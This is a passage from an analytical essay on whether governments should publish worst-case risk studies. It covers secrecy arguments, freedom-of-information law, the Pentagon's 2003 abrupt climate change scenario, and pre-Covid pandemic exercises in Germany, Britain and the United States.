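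The argument for secrecy is even stronger when a study contains information that another government shared in confidence, since publishing it could lead that government to stop sharing. In both cases, though, the harm comes from particular passages, which editors can often cut or rewrite to describe a danger without naming a country, although leaving out the names would not disguise which countries depend on the Himalayan rivers. Governments sometimes accept the harm. Laurie Laybourn, the climate-risk researcher, told the Environmental Audit Committee that some details of similar work in Germany are public.

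The last argument for secrecy is that readers will treat a worst case as a prediction. They may well do so, even after reading the disclaimer. Bostrom recounts an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated how many countries Africa has. Those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates, though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with Africa. A headline figure of 800,000 deaths could similarly influence even a reader who noticed the word "unlikely".

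But the ministers and officials who read secret studies make this mistake too, as British planners did with influenza. Extracts from a secret study may also leak without the pages that explain how improbable the scenario is. Bostrom points out that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more information. A department can print the likelihood beside the death toll and publish a milder scenario alongside the severe one. Some campaigners will still quote only the death toll, as opponents of nuclear power did after 1957, but governments already tolerate such selective quotation of crime and unemployment figures.

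### What outsiders can do with a study

The simplest argument for publication is that a government can't prepare a country by itself. This argument is persuasive when people outside the government could reduce the harm, need information from the study to do so, and would act on it.

Lieutenant General Richard Nugee gave the Environmental Audit Committee an example from the Second World War. In 1938 Britain imported 75% of its food. The "Dig for Victory" campaign then produced a million tonnes of vegetables a year from back gardens, with local councils teaching people to plant them. Nugee said people joined in because they understood that the country couldn't survive on imports. He thought putting Britain on a war footing over ecosystem collapse today would backfire, because most people would ask what on earth the government was talking about.

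The example supports disclosing the danger, but not every detail. A gardener in 1941 needed to know that food was short, but didn't need to know which convoy was carrying the wheat. A supermarket or a port authority would need more detail than a gardener. Publication also doesn't guarantee action. Governments and companies have ignored many public studies, including several on pandemics.

A second argument is that outsiders find mistakes. Sarah Redicker, the Exeter researcher who found the flaw in the British assessment's migration statistic, told the committee that governments often don't publish such reports because they invite a lot of scrutiny. A department could show the text to a few reviewers with security clearance, but it would have to guess which specialists it needed. Suppose each qualified reader has a 5% chance of noticing a particular error. Five independent reviewers would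 have a 23% chance of catching it, and a hundred would have a chance above 99%. Real readers are less independent than that, and many would never open the report, but a small panel will still miss errors that a larger readership would catch.

Voters and legislators also need to judge whether the government's response is adequate. A study's summary may be enough for a first judgement. Blake Stephenson, a Conservative MP, compared the published British text with the country's record on nature, which showed only three of 23 international targets for 2030 on track. But to judge whether a food reserve is large enough, MPs would need to know how large a shortage the analysts expect, which a summary may leave out.

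Defenders of secrecy can reply that elected representatives could read the full text in confidence and judge on everyone's behalf. This would be reasonable if the people who withhold studies had no interest in the outcome, but they often do. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders unsurprisingly see publication as dangerous, because access to secrets gives them status and power. An official who says a study is too sensitive to release may be sincere, but that claim is weaker evidence than the same claim from somebody with nothing to lose from publication.

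### The delayed disclosure trap

Laybourn thinks governments that delay admitting a threat can become stuck, and calls this the delayed disclosure trap. The news gets worse the longer a government waits, which gives it more reason to hold some of it back. People can't act on what they haven't been told, so the danger grows, and the next admission is more frightening and disruptive than the one the government avoided.

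Keeping a threat secret can be the rational choice for a minister. Suppose that admitting the threat today would cause the minister 10 units of political damage, and that a leak would cause 20. If the minister expects a 30% chance of a leak before leaving office, silence causes 6 units on average and looks like the better choice. By the time a successor arrives, both figures have doubled, to 20 and 40, but with the same chance of a leak, silence causes only 12 on average. If this pattern continues, no minister has a selfish reason to speak, however bad things get. If the chance of a leak had been 60%, silence would have caused the first minister 12 units on average, and speaking would have been the better choice. On these assumptions, a rule that makes exposure likely would do more to encourage disclosure than an appeal to conscience.

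Laybourn described the trap to MPs as a concern, not as a pattern anyone had measured, and it fits some cases better than others. It fits the American reactor study fairly well, because the estimated toll rose as reactors grew. In the case of Kondo's study, the danger shrank as workers brought the plant under control, which made disclosure easier, so the trap fits badly. A change of government can also end the trap, because new ministers can blame their predecessors.

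Releasing warnings too early is also harmful, because people soon stop listening to a government that announces every unfinished one. The trap is therefore a good argument for releasing a study promptly once it is finished, but not for releasing rough drafts.

### The legal tests

British and American information laws recognise several of these arguments, but the two countries weigh them differently.

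| Argument for secrecy | Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 | America's Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frank advice | Exemptions for policy-making and for free and frank advice | Exemption 5, which includes the deliberative process privilege |
| Use to an enemy | Exemptions for national security and for intelligence bodies | Exemption 1, for properly classified information |
| Panic | None by name; the nearest covers danger to health or safety | None by name |
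| Foreign relations | Exemption for international relations | Exemption 1, if properly classified |
| Misreading | None | A minor part of the case for the deliberative process privilege |

Most of the British exemptions in the table are "qualified", which means that the authority must also apply a public interest test. It may withhold the information only if the public interest in maintaining the exemption "outweighs the public interest in disclosing" it, wording quoted in *Cumulative Public Interest Exemptions in the Supreme Court* on the legal blog Panopticon. If the two interests are equal, the authority must release the information. The exemption for information that came from the intelligence agencies, or relates to them, is absolute, so the test does not apply. Requests for environmental information fall under separate regulations, which contain an explicit presumption in favour of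 disclosure.

A recent case changed how officials weigh secrecy against disclosure. In 2017 the journalist Brendan Montague asked for information about working groups on trade after Brexit, and the government withheld some of it under exemptions including the one for international relations, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *A Weighty Issue* (2025). In *Department for Business and Trade (Respondent) v The Information Commissioner (Appellant)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court ruled by three to two that an authority relying on several qualified exemptions should add them together rather than weigh each one separately, as Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court backs cumulative approach under freedom of information regime* reported.

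Suppose the public interest in disclosing a study could be scored at 10, the interest in protecting relations with another country at 6, and the interest in protecting policy advice at 7. If each reason for secrecy is weighed separately, disclosure outweighs both and the government must publish. If the two are added together, they come to 13 and the government may refuse. Scenario studies often touch on policy, defence and foreign relations at once, so the ruling matters more for them than for most documents. *Supreme Court Narrows the Route To FOI Disclosure* (2025), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, concluded that the ruling had made government information harder to obtain.

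In the United States, the deliberative process privilege protects documents that officials or their advisers wrote before a decision and as part of making it. It can cover a consultant's report as well as a civil servant's. Agencies must normally separate out purely factual material and release it. Since 2016, they can withhold the rest only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would cause harm, and they can't use the privilege for records that are at least 25 years old.

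An agency can also lose the privilege if it expressly adopts a document as its own position. The rule is sensible, because the public should be able to read the reasons for a decision. But it gives an agency a motive to avoid endorsing a study it privately agrees with, since accepting the findings in public could oblige it to release the text.

The exemption for classified information applies if officials classified the information properly under an executive order, with no general balancing of public interests. Barack Obama's order of 2009 required officials to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, and forbade classifying information to prevent embarrassment. Since 1974 judges have been able to inspect classified documents in private, but they usually defer to agencies' predictions of harm. This makes the ban on hiding embarrassment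 difficult to enforce, since a study can be both embarrassing and dangerous to release, and officials need to mention only the danger.

### Between open and closed

A government doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Course | Arguments for secrecy that it meets | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary with a closed annex | Use to an enemy, foreign relations | Outsiders can't tell whether the summary is faithful |
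| Confidential reading by legislators | Use to an enemy, panic, foreign relations, misreading | People who must prepare still can't see the study |
| Release after a fixed time | Frank advice in part, and any harm that fades | The study may come out too late to be useful |
| Independent review of redactions | None directly, but it tests whether each one applies | Depends on the reviewer's expertise and powers |

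A summary with a closed annex works best when the authors plan for it from the start. They can then put the list of vulnerable ports in the annex and keep the probabilities in the public text. If officials cut down a finished report, they have to decide what to remove sentence by sentence, and they tend to remove embarrassing passages along with dangerous ones. Someone who has read both versions could certify that the summary is accurate, which is why Nugee's assurance about the short version of his own defence report is useful.

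A government gives up very little by letting legislators read a study in confidence, so it is odd that the British government had still not let the Environmental Audit Committee read the full text by July 2026. But legislators who read a study this way can't explain its contents to the public or show a doubtful statistic to a specialist. After his briefing on Australia's climate intelligence, Senator David Pocock could tell the public that it was terrifying, but not what voters should demand.

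Release after a fixed time suits candid advice. Laybourn told MPs that Clement Attlee, soon after becoming prime minister in 1945, wrote a four-page memo about how the atomic bomb had changed everything. Attlee wrote it for his colleagues, and historians can now read it. But a farmer deciding what to plant can't wait that long for a study's findings, so the delay should depend on the reason for secrecy. A gap in a stockpile may be sensitive for two years and a diplomatic insult for perhaps ten, but instructions for making a pathogen never become safe to publish. Setting the release date when the government orders the study would also weaken the delayed disclosure trap, because ministers would know that the findings would come out whatever they did.

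The people withholding a study may be the ones it embarrasses, so some countries allow independent review. Britain's Information Commissioner and tribunals can examine withheld documents. In the United States, an interagency panel hears appeals over classification and has often overruled the agency that wanted secrecy. Reviewers need enough technical knowledge to recognise an information hazard, and some independence from the department concerned. They also need the power to order publication, because if they can only advise, the officials who withheld the study still make the final decision.

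## The Pentagon's 2003 climate scenario and the dispute over its credibility

Officials who fear that readers will mistake a worst case for a prediction could cite the Pentagon's 2003 study of abrupt climate change. The study stated on its first page that its scenario was not the most likely one, but within months a British newspaper presented it as a secret warning to the president. Ten years later, American critics mocked the study because The Hague had not flooded.

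Readers can't check a new scenario against events that haven't happened yet, so they usually judge it by its authors, their method, the evidence for each step, and what the sponsor stood to gain. The evidence matters most, but it is rarely equally good throughout. A scenario may begin with measurements from an ice core and end with a guess about what a government short of food would do, and readers who trust the measurements may extend that trust to the guess. From the method, readers can tell whether somebody else could follow the same steps and where the authors went beyond the evidence.

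Readers who can't judge the evidence themselves can use a study's authors and sponsor as a rough guide to its credibility. A good record helps if the authors earned it on similar questions, but an expert on the oil market may know little about ocean currents. A finding that goes against the sponsor's interests deserves somewhat more trust, because the sponsor had no reason to want it. That extra trust is justified only if the sponsor accepts the finding, and the Pentagon did not clearly accept this one.

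### An ancient cooling moved to 2010

Andrew Marshall, known in the Pentagon as Yoda, had run its internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, since 1973. According to *Making Sense of Abrupt Climate Change, or What Would Yoda Do?* (Hsu, 2004), Marshall read a 2002 report on abrupt climate change by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. He then hired Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall, of the California consultancy Global Business Network, to study how such a change would affect nations. The Associated Press reported that the Pentagon paid about $100,000 for the work.

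The scenario depends on an ocean current called the Atlantic conveyor. Warm, salty water flows north, loses heat to the air and becomes dense enough to sink, then returns south at depth. The sinking draws more warm water north. Melting ice and extra rain dilute the northern water, making it lighter and less likely to sink. With enough fresh water, the conveyor could slow or stop. Northern Europe would then lose much of its heat supply, so global warming could make part of the world colder.

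Schwartz and Randall (2003), in *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications for United States National Security*, considered three past coolings as models.

| Cooling | Fall in temperature | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Younger Dryas, about 12,700 years ago | At least 27°F (15°C) in Greenland | About 1,300 years |
| The event of 8,200 years ago | About 5°F (3°C) in Greenland | About a century |
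| Little Ice Age, from 1300 to 1850 | The mildest of the three, with no figure given | About 550 years |

"An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications for United States National Security" supposes that a cooling like the one about 8,200 years ago begins in 2010. In the scenario, average temperatures fall by up to 5°F in Asia and North America and up to 6°F in northern Europe by 2020, while parts of the southern hemisphere warm by up to 4°F. Northern Europe gets nearly 30% less rain. Harvests shrink by 10–25%, and since only five or six regions grow most of the world's surplus grain, the rest can't make up for losses in a few of them.

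In the rest of the study's scenario, this weather leads to war. Countries that run short of food, water and energy either fortify their borders or fight. A table of conflicts lists a skirmish between France and Germany over the Rhine in 2022 and, in 2025, civil war in China and a confrontation between American and Chinese warships in the Persian Gulf. The United States avoids catastrophic losses. The study recommends better climate models, "no-regrets" measures such as improved water management, and research into deliberately warming the planet with gases like hydrofluorocarbons if it begins to cool.

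The scientists Schwartz and Randall interviewed supported the project but called the scenario extreme, because the changes would most likely strike a few regions rather than the whole globe and might be considerably smaller. The fall of 5°F, for example, comes from Greenland. Schwartz and Randall thought that falls nearly as large were likely around the North Atlantic, but their scenario has equally large falls in Asia. They admitted that existing models could not confirm their assumptions and that their conclusions about national security were "only hypothetical".

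### From Fortune to The Observer

The study carries the date October 2003. The public first heard of it from the business magazine Fortune, where Stipp (2004), in *The Pentagon's Weather Nightmare*, described an unclassified report that the Pentagon had agreed to share, and printed an abridged version. Stipp told readers that it "doesn't pretend to be a forecast". Later accounts date the issue to either 26 January or 9 February 2004, perhaps because magazines go on sale before the date on the cover. (The Associated Press had Marshall ordering the study in October and receiving it in February, which contradicts both the study's own date and Fortune.)

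On 22 February The Observer, a London Sunday newspaper, ran a story headlined "Now the Pentagon tells Bush: climate change will destroy us". The story, reprinted in the South African weekly Mail & Guardian as *Disaster looms* (2004), differed from the study in several ways.

| The Observer | Schwartz and Randall |
|---|---|
| Major European cities will sink beneath rising seas | A storm in 2007 breaks Dutch levees and makes a few coastal cities unlivable |
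| Britain will have a "Siberian" climate by 2020 | North-western Europe becomes more like Siberia; Britain appears by name only in a list of nuclear powers |
| Nuclear conflict will erupt | More countries acquire nuclear weapons, and three that have them skirmish at their borders |
| The threat "vastly eclipses" terrorism, according to unnamed experts | No comparison with terrorism |

The most important change was from "could" to "will". Schwartz and Randall had made this easy by writing the scenario in the present tense and dating each disaster, so any paragraph quoted alone reads like a prediction. Their interviews didn't help much. Randall told The Observer that the climate change could start tomorrow and nobody would know for five years, but he told a reporter for the Knight Ridder newspapers that it was "an unlikely event" (Borenstein, 2004, *Climate change could cause global woe*).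 Both statements can be true, but readers who see only the first get a very different idea of the study.

The Pentagon played the study down over the following days. AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004) quoted Marshall as saying that there was significant scientific evidence on the subject but that "much of what this study predicts is still speculation". This was a fair description of the contents, but by saying "predicts" he accepted the newspaper's reading of the study as a prediction. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the study had not fully satisfied Marshall's needs and would not go to Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary. The environmental magazine Grist, in *Apocalyptic Pentagon report on global warming could spur action on Capitol Hill* (2004), quoted a White House spokeswoman, Dana Perino, who had not read the study but was sure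 it was "not a foundation for new policy".

### Secret, leaked or just unpublished

The study was unclassified and Fortune had already printed much of it, so it was not secret. It is a little less clear whether anyone suppressed it. The Observer said it had been suppressed for four months, apparently counting from the date on the study to the newspaper's own story, and AFP (2004) repeated in a report from London that defence chiefs had covered it up. Paul Harris, who had reported the story for The Observer, was more careful in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Pentagon Report*, saying that the study wasn't meant to be classified but that the Pentagon had so far refused to release it.

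Most other accounts suggest that people could get the report. The research blog beSpacific dates its public release to early February, before The Observer's story. Borenstein received a copy on 23 February. VOA's *Pentagon Downplays Climate Change Report It Commissioned* (2004) reported that the Pentagon denied suppressing anything and was giving copies to reporters who asked. Greenpeace had put the full text online by 24 February, as a reader pointed out in Boing Boing's *Pentagon warns Bush* (2004).

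The copy in the Defense Department's technical library has a cataloguing form marked "Approved for public release, distribution unlimited". The report is dated October 2003, but the form doesn't show when officials approved its release, so they could have done so before Fortune asked or after The Observer complained. The form also lists the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, as having done the work, which is either a mistake or a result of how the contract was arranged.

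The accounts also disagree on whether the study was leaked. West Side Spirit's *The Day After Tomorrow*, a New York column, credited Marshall with leaking it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to climate regulation, joked in *Green Grow the Pressies* that The Observer had presumably obtained it by "the furtive and dangerous method of asking". These versions differ less than they appear to, because an official who shows an unpublished report to one magazine has released it selectively, which some people would call a leak.

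Marshall's office most likely finished the study, saw no need to publish it, shared it with Fortune, and handed out copies more freely after the controversy began. If officials did turn The Observer away after helping Fortune, they showed favouritism, but anyone could already read the main findings in the magazine. Harris's remark is the only evidence of a refusal, and it is not enough to support a charge of suppression. Jeremy Symons, a former Environmental Protection Agency official, told The Observer that the White House was burying evidence of climate change. But if the study never reached Rumsfeld, the White House probably did not have it.

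Readers still had some reason to believe the accusation. A few days earlier, the Union of Concerned Scientists had accused the Bush administration of suppressing and distorting research across many agencies, as openDemocracy's *Einstein's gravediggers* (2004) recounted. A government with that reputation will find it hard to persuade people that it did not deliberately withhold a particular report.

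### The sponsor, the authors and the interviews

Much of the argument that followed was about people and institutions. Bob Watson, chief scientist at the World Bank, told The Observer that the Pentagon was generally conservative and that President Bush would find its warning hard to dismiss. Brookings' *A Grave and Gathering Threat* (2004) likewise treated the study as the work of the "widely respected" Office of Net Assessment. This reasoning gives extra credit to a finding that goes against its sponsor's interests. But Watson was crediting the study's writers with the Pentagon's reputation. The Pentagon had only commissioned the study, through an office whose job was to imagine remote threats, and Marshall had called much of it speculation.

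The blog Fabius Maximus made the reverse argument in 2019, that the Defense Department eagerly joins any alarm that might bring it money. That fits this case badly, since a department hoping to profit from the alarm would hardly have played the study down. The Fraser Institute's *Climate Alarmists Misrepresent Pentagon Report* went further, claiming that Pentagon planners had decided the scenario was about as likely as a Martian invasion. Marshall's actual statement was much more respectful of the scenario and referred to significant evidence.

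*The Pentagon and Climate Change* (2004), an essay in the socialist magazine Monthly Review, made the best attack on the scenario's authors. It recalled that Schwartz had co-written *The Long Boom*, a 1999 book in which the new digital economy would keep growth high until at least 2020, possibly at 6% a year worldwide. The stock market fell sharply the year after the book came out. This is a reasonable ground for doubting Schwartz's sense of proportion, although it has no bearing on the scenario's claims about the ocean. Schwartz told Borenstein about earlier scenarios that had come true, including planning in 1983 for the end of the Soviet Union. But anyone who writes scenarios for decades will get some right, and nobody can judge how much those successes mean without a list of the failures.

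The same essay criticised the study for putting most of the conflict in poor countries and showing the United States acting only in defence. Marshall's office might well have preferred such a picture, but the complaint is about half right. The American role is mostly defensive, but in the scenario the United States also breaks a water treaty with Mexico and sends its navy to the Gulf. Europe has its own column in the table of conflicts, with the European Union close to collapse by 2025.

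The study's method drew less comment than it deserved. Schwartz and Randall interviewed leading climate scientists, did some further research and took several drafts back to the scientists for review, but ran no climate model. According to Harris, the scientists spoke off the record so that they would be more forthcoming. That may have worked, but readers cannot tell which scientist supported which claim, or whether anyone supported the dates. The study has only two footnotes. This level of sourcing may be enough for an exercise meant to start a conversation among planners, but it is much too little for a document that Watson and others wanted to use against a president.

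### What climate scientists thought

The most damaging review came from Wallace Broecker, the Columbia University geochemist who first linked the conveyor to abrupt climate change. In *Future Global Warming Scenarios*, a letter to the journal Science, Broecker (2004) objected to both the timing and the severity of the scenario. He argued that a shutdown caused by greenhouse warming would more likely take a century than a decade. He also considered the cooling of 8,200 years ago a poor guide, because scientists think it began when huge meltwater lakes along the edge of the Canadian ice sheet burst into the Atlantic, and no comparable lakes remain. Broecker suspected that spreading sea ice had amplified the ancient coolings, and pointed out that this would become less likely as the planet warmed.

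Broecker also told Hsu that the conveyor would collapse only after the planet had warmed by 7 to 11°F. At the scenario's pre-2010 rate of 0.5°F a decade, even 7°F of warming would take 140 years. John Wallace, an atmospheric scientist who helped write the National Research Council report, doubted that the conveyor was the only explanation for past changes and suggested that the tropical oceans might matter more. The UN climate panel had concluded in 2001 that the conveyor could shut down completely after 2100. The scenario put the shutdown about ninety years earlier, though the scientists who discussed it did not rule out an early shutdown.

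Some scientists welcomed the study despite its faults. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, then at Britain's Tyndall Centre for climate research, told The Observer that it should be the "tipping point" in persuading Bush. In another interview he said the study presented one possible outcome out of many. Broecker thought exaggerated scenarios did harm by deepening the political division over global warming.

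Later research mostly supports Broecker on timing. Scientists have measured the Atlantic circulation with moored instruments since 2004. It did not collapse in 2010, though it weakened by about 30% for roughly a year in 2009–2010 before recovering. In 2025 Jonathan Baker of Britain's Met Office and colleagues simulated extreme warming or extreme inflows of fresh water in 34 climate models. The circulation weakened but did not stop completely in any of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface. The researchers concluded that a collapse this century was unlikely.

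Other researchers, however, expect serious trouble later. Also in 2025, Sybren Drijfhout of the Dutch meteorological institute and colleagues examined models that ran beyond 2100. With high emissions, the mixing of surface and deep water failed around the middle of this century in all of them, and the deep northern part of the circulation later shut down. A weak, shallow current remained, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Schwartz and Randall described a real danger, but the science did not support their timetable.

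### "None of that has happened"

As the scenario's dates began to pass, critics compared it with what had happened. In a 2014 Washington Times article, *Pentagon wrestles with bogus climate warnings as funds shifted to green agenda*, Scarborough listed several events from the scenario and concluded that "none of that has happened". Newman (2014), in *Pentagon Ridiculed for Debunked “Climate” Report*, called the study "wrong about literally everything". Fabius Maximus reviewed the dates again in 2019 and could not find any climate scientist who had condemned the study, although Broecker had done so in a well-known scientific journal.

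| Episode | Date in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A storm makes The Hague unlivable | 2007 | The city is still inhabited |
| Levee failures create an inland sea in California | Around 2007 | One levee in the area failed in 2004 and flooded farmland, but no inland sea formed |
| Arctic sea ice is mostly gone in summer | 2010 | About 4.6 million square kilometres remained at that year's minimum |
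| The Atlantic conveyor starts to collapse | 2010 | It weakened temporarily |
| Russia joins the European Union | 2018 | It did not |
| France and Germany skirmish over the Rhine | 2022 | They did not |

Newman's "everything" is an exaggeration, because the scenario also had the planet continuing to warm until 2010, which it did. Scarborough misread one item on his list. He wrote that the consultants had expected global temperatures to rise by as much as 0.5 degrees a year, but they gave that rate only for "some locations" and put worldwide warming at 0.5°F a decade. The consultants are partly to blame for the confusion, because on the same page they capped warming in the worst-hit regions at 2°F a decade, and 0.5°F a year would be 5°F a decade. They probably wrote "year" when they meant "decade", and nobody corrected it.

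Defenders replied that the critics had not read the study. Daily Kos' *New Decade of Denial Begins With Same Old Dishonesty Regarding 2004 DoD Climate Reporting* pointed out in 2020 that the study's opening words are "Imagining the Unthinkable". This is a good answer to anyone who treats the flooding of The Hague as a forecast, but it is too convenient as a defence of the whole study because it would excuse every mistake in it.

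### What events can show

When a disaster doesn't happen, someone who called it likely should lose much more credibility than someone who called it unlikely. Suppose that in 2003 one expert put the chance of the ocean conveyor collapsing during the 2010s at 60%, another put it at 2%, and a reader found them equally credible. A decade without a collapse was 40% likely if the first expert was right and 98% likely if the second was. The reader should now put the chance that the second expert was right at about 71%. Schwartz and Randall called the risk "uncertain and quite possibly small", so a decade without a collapse is consistent with their description.

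Episodes that came true are equally hard to interpret, because they don't necessarily support the reasoning behind them. In the scenario, Japan acquires the means to project military force in 2012 because the climate has caused regional instability. Japan did decide in 2018 to adapt two ships to carry fighter jets, but it did so because it was worried about China's armed forces, not a failing ocean current.

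A study that disclaims prediction can still be wrong, because the disclaimer covers only the imagined events. If it covered everything, the authors could frighten people without risking their reputations, and paying for such work would be foolish. Outside the scenario, Schwartz and Randall made claims about the real world. They presented the falling saltiness of the North Atlantic as early evidence that a collapse "may be imminent". They thought it quite plausible that clear and reliable evidence of an imminent shift would appear within a decade, and they told readers to ask when abrupt change would happen, not whether it would. More than twenty years later no such evidence has appeared. These passages look badly overconfident and are hard to reconcile with the caution on the first page.

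Even if a scenario never happens, readers can use history to test the general rules that connect its steps. Drawing on the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc, Schwartz and Randall wrote that humans raid every time they must choose between starving and raiding. Their study mentions the Irish famine of the 1840s, in which a million people died. Many others emigrated, but the Irish did not invade anyone. This exception refutes "every time". A weaker rule, that hunger makes war somewhat more likely, would have supported a much less dramatic table of conflicts.

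An office that produces many scenarios can be tested in a way that a single study can't. Suppose it wrote 40 over the years, each with a stated 5% chance of happening within a decade, and the events were independent. About two should happen. The chance of none happening would be 13%, so that result would be only weak evidence against the office. With 100 scenarios, the chance would be only 0.6%, and if none happened, outsiders could fairly conclude that the office exaggerates. This test requires a probability for each scenario, and Schwartz and Randall never gave one. The worry about immunity is therefore partly justified in their case, though stating a probability would have removed much of it.

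Scenarios are meant to improve planning, but none of the following accounts identifies a decision that this one improved. Scarborough wrote that people credit the study with starting the movement to treat climate change as a matter of national security. In 2004 Grist reported that two Senate committees expected to hold hearings on global warming, one of them partly about the study. But Schwartz complained in a radio interview that hype had made the report a "taboo topic", and Hsu described it that October as buried for now at the Pentagon.

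The report's first recommendation was research into how the circulation works and how to tell whether it was changing. Scientists began measuring it across the Atlantic within weeks of The Observer's story, but the report may not have prompted this work, since they had been planning the instruments since before Marshall ordered the study.

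## Pandemic studies that were available and little used

Before Covid-19, Germany, Britain and the United States had each studied a hypothetical pandemic in detail. In all three countries, people with the power to act had the findings and did little about them. The consequences are easier to judge here than with the Pentagon's climate scenario. That study also had little effect, but the ocean current collapse it described did not happen.

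Making little use of an available study is neglect, whereas suppression is keeping a study from people who should see it. A ministry neglects a study if it has the findings, the authority to act and enough time, but still does little. Turning down a recommendation is not neglect if somebody weighed it and chose to spend the money elsewhere, even if that was a bad choice. The best evidence of neglect is therefore the absence of any decision. A government can also do both, by ignoring a report and hiding it from others who would have used it.

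### Germany's invented virus

German law requires the federal government to analyse dangers to the population and report to parliament every year. In 2012 a committee of ministries chose to analyse a flood and an epidemic. The Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency, led the work on the epidemic, and parliament published the result in January 2013 in the federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012*.

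The institute invented a virus called Modi-SARS, almost identical to the SARS virus of 2003 but easier to pass on early in the illness. In the scenario it jumps from wild animals to people at markets in South-East Asia. Ten infected travellers bring it to Germany, including an exhibitor at a trade fair and a student returning from a semester in China. Each infected person infects three others, but this falls to 1.6 during the year or so when quarantine, school closures and similar measures work. Immunity lasts about a year, so people can catch a mutated version. Germany goes through three waves before a vaccine is available after about three years.

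At the peak of the first wave, 6 million people are ill at once. Without the measures, 19 million would be ill, and the peak would come after 170 days instead of 300. More than 4 million people need hospital care, but the country has only 500,000 hospital beds. Over the three years there are 78 million illnesses, some of them second infections. About one in ten is fatal, so at least 7.5 million people die. The analysts expected such an event once in 100 to 1,000 years, or a chance of roughly 1–10% in any decade.

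Germany recorded about 170,000 Covid-19 deaths in the first three years, around 2% of the scenario's toll. Other parts of the scenario were much closer to what happened. Hospitals and surgeries that relied on quick deliveries ran short of protective equipment and disinfectant. The analysts also expected that, before the first wave was over, people would start looking for culprits and asking whether the country had prepared properly.

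The analysis was intended as a sober inventory, so it recommended no measures. Politicians and administrators were to decide which risks to accept and what to do about the rest. It comes closest to a recommendation in a footnote, which says that Germany had no guidelines for choosing between patients in a pandemic and should address the question before a crisis. German medical societies published such guidelines on 25 March 2020, during the first wave.

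In July 2020, MPs from the Left party asked what had become of the analysis. The federal government replied that parliament's interior committee had put the report on its agenda three times in 2013 and discussed it once, on 17 June. It said that preparing for pandemics was the job of the sixteen states, and that it did not know whether any of them had evaluated the risk or acted on it. It cited a 2017 law on food supplies that drew partly on the analysis and a national influenza pandemic plan from the same year, but named no stockpile of masks. Ministers decided to create a national reserve of protective equipment only in June 2020.

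The government also argued that Modi-SARS differed substantially from the real virus. That is a fair point about the death toll, but masks can run short even if fewer than one in ten patients die. Its reply about disinfectant was weaker. The MPs cited a trade association whose head said the analysis had never reached manufacturers, and the government answered that the report was public and any industry could have read it. This was true, but disinfectant manufacturers are unlikely to search parliamentary papers for mentions of their products.

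Officials still knew of the study in 2019. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2017* (2019), which reached parliament nine months before the first German case, has a section on the earlier analyses.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, Britain held a three-day exercise, Cygnus, that simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. More than 950 people took part, including ministers, health officials, prison staff and eight of the local groups in which councils and emergency services plan for disasters.

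The report, finished in July 2017, found that Britain's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" (quoted by Peters in *Lloyd*, an article in a local government magazine). Its 22 detailed lessons included the need to draft emergency laws in advance and to work out how care homes and home carers would manage if hospitals sent patients home early to free beds.

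Ministers responded by setting up a board in 2017 to carry out the work. The board's output included a draft pandemic bill that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. But The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that the programme was already two years behind schedule by 2019, when preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal delayed it further. The board went about a year without meeting.

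In April 2020 Hancock, the health secretary, told a radio interviewer that officials had assured him all of Exercise Cygnus's recommendations had been carried out. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later found that only eight of the 22 were complete by June 2020. The inquiry's exhibit on the follow-up, *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation* (2020), dates from that month. That is a poor record, but the count gives every recommendation equal weight. Drafting a bill probably mattered more than several of the smaller items, and finishing a plan for influenza might not have helped much against a coronavirus.

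The report stayed confidential until The Guardian published a leaked copy in May 2020, and the government released it that autumn. Peters reported that Mark Lloyd, who ran the association of English and Welsh councils, told the Inquiry the lessons had been kept secret from local government. The secrecy was not complete, because some councils had taken part in the exercise. But councils organise social care, one of the main weaknesses the exercise exposed, and a recommendation about home carers would probably have been of little use to an enemy. Central government neglected the study, and its refusal to share the lessons with councils looks like suppression.

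### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. The last one lasted four days and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, tourists catch a new influenza virus in China and carry it home, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days later in the outbreak, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospitalizations and 586,000 deaths. Covid-19 had killed more people than that in the United States by the middle of 2021.

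HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that participants in the exercise could not agree who was in charge. A presidential directive allowed HHS to lead the response but gave it no power to assign tasks to other departments. HHS and the emergency agency FEMA kept their information in separate computer systems, and each sent briefings to the White House. States did not know how to ask for supplies. The United States could not make enough vaccines, masks or syringes, and HHS had no money to buy them quickly. The report recommended that Congress and the White House budget office consider a $10 billion emergency fund, that the government settle in writing how HHS would lead, and that HHS look into making more supplies in the United States.

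HHS's draft *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, dated October 2019 and marked "do not distribute", stated that the supply chain "cannot" meet demand in a global pandemic. In the final report's list of findings, "cannot" became "may not". The change may have been an ordinary edit rather than the deliberate softening it looks like, because the letter at the front of the final report says that world production will not be sufficient.

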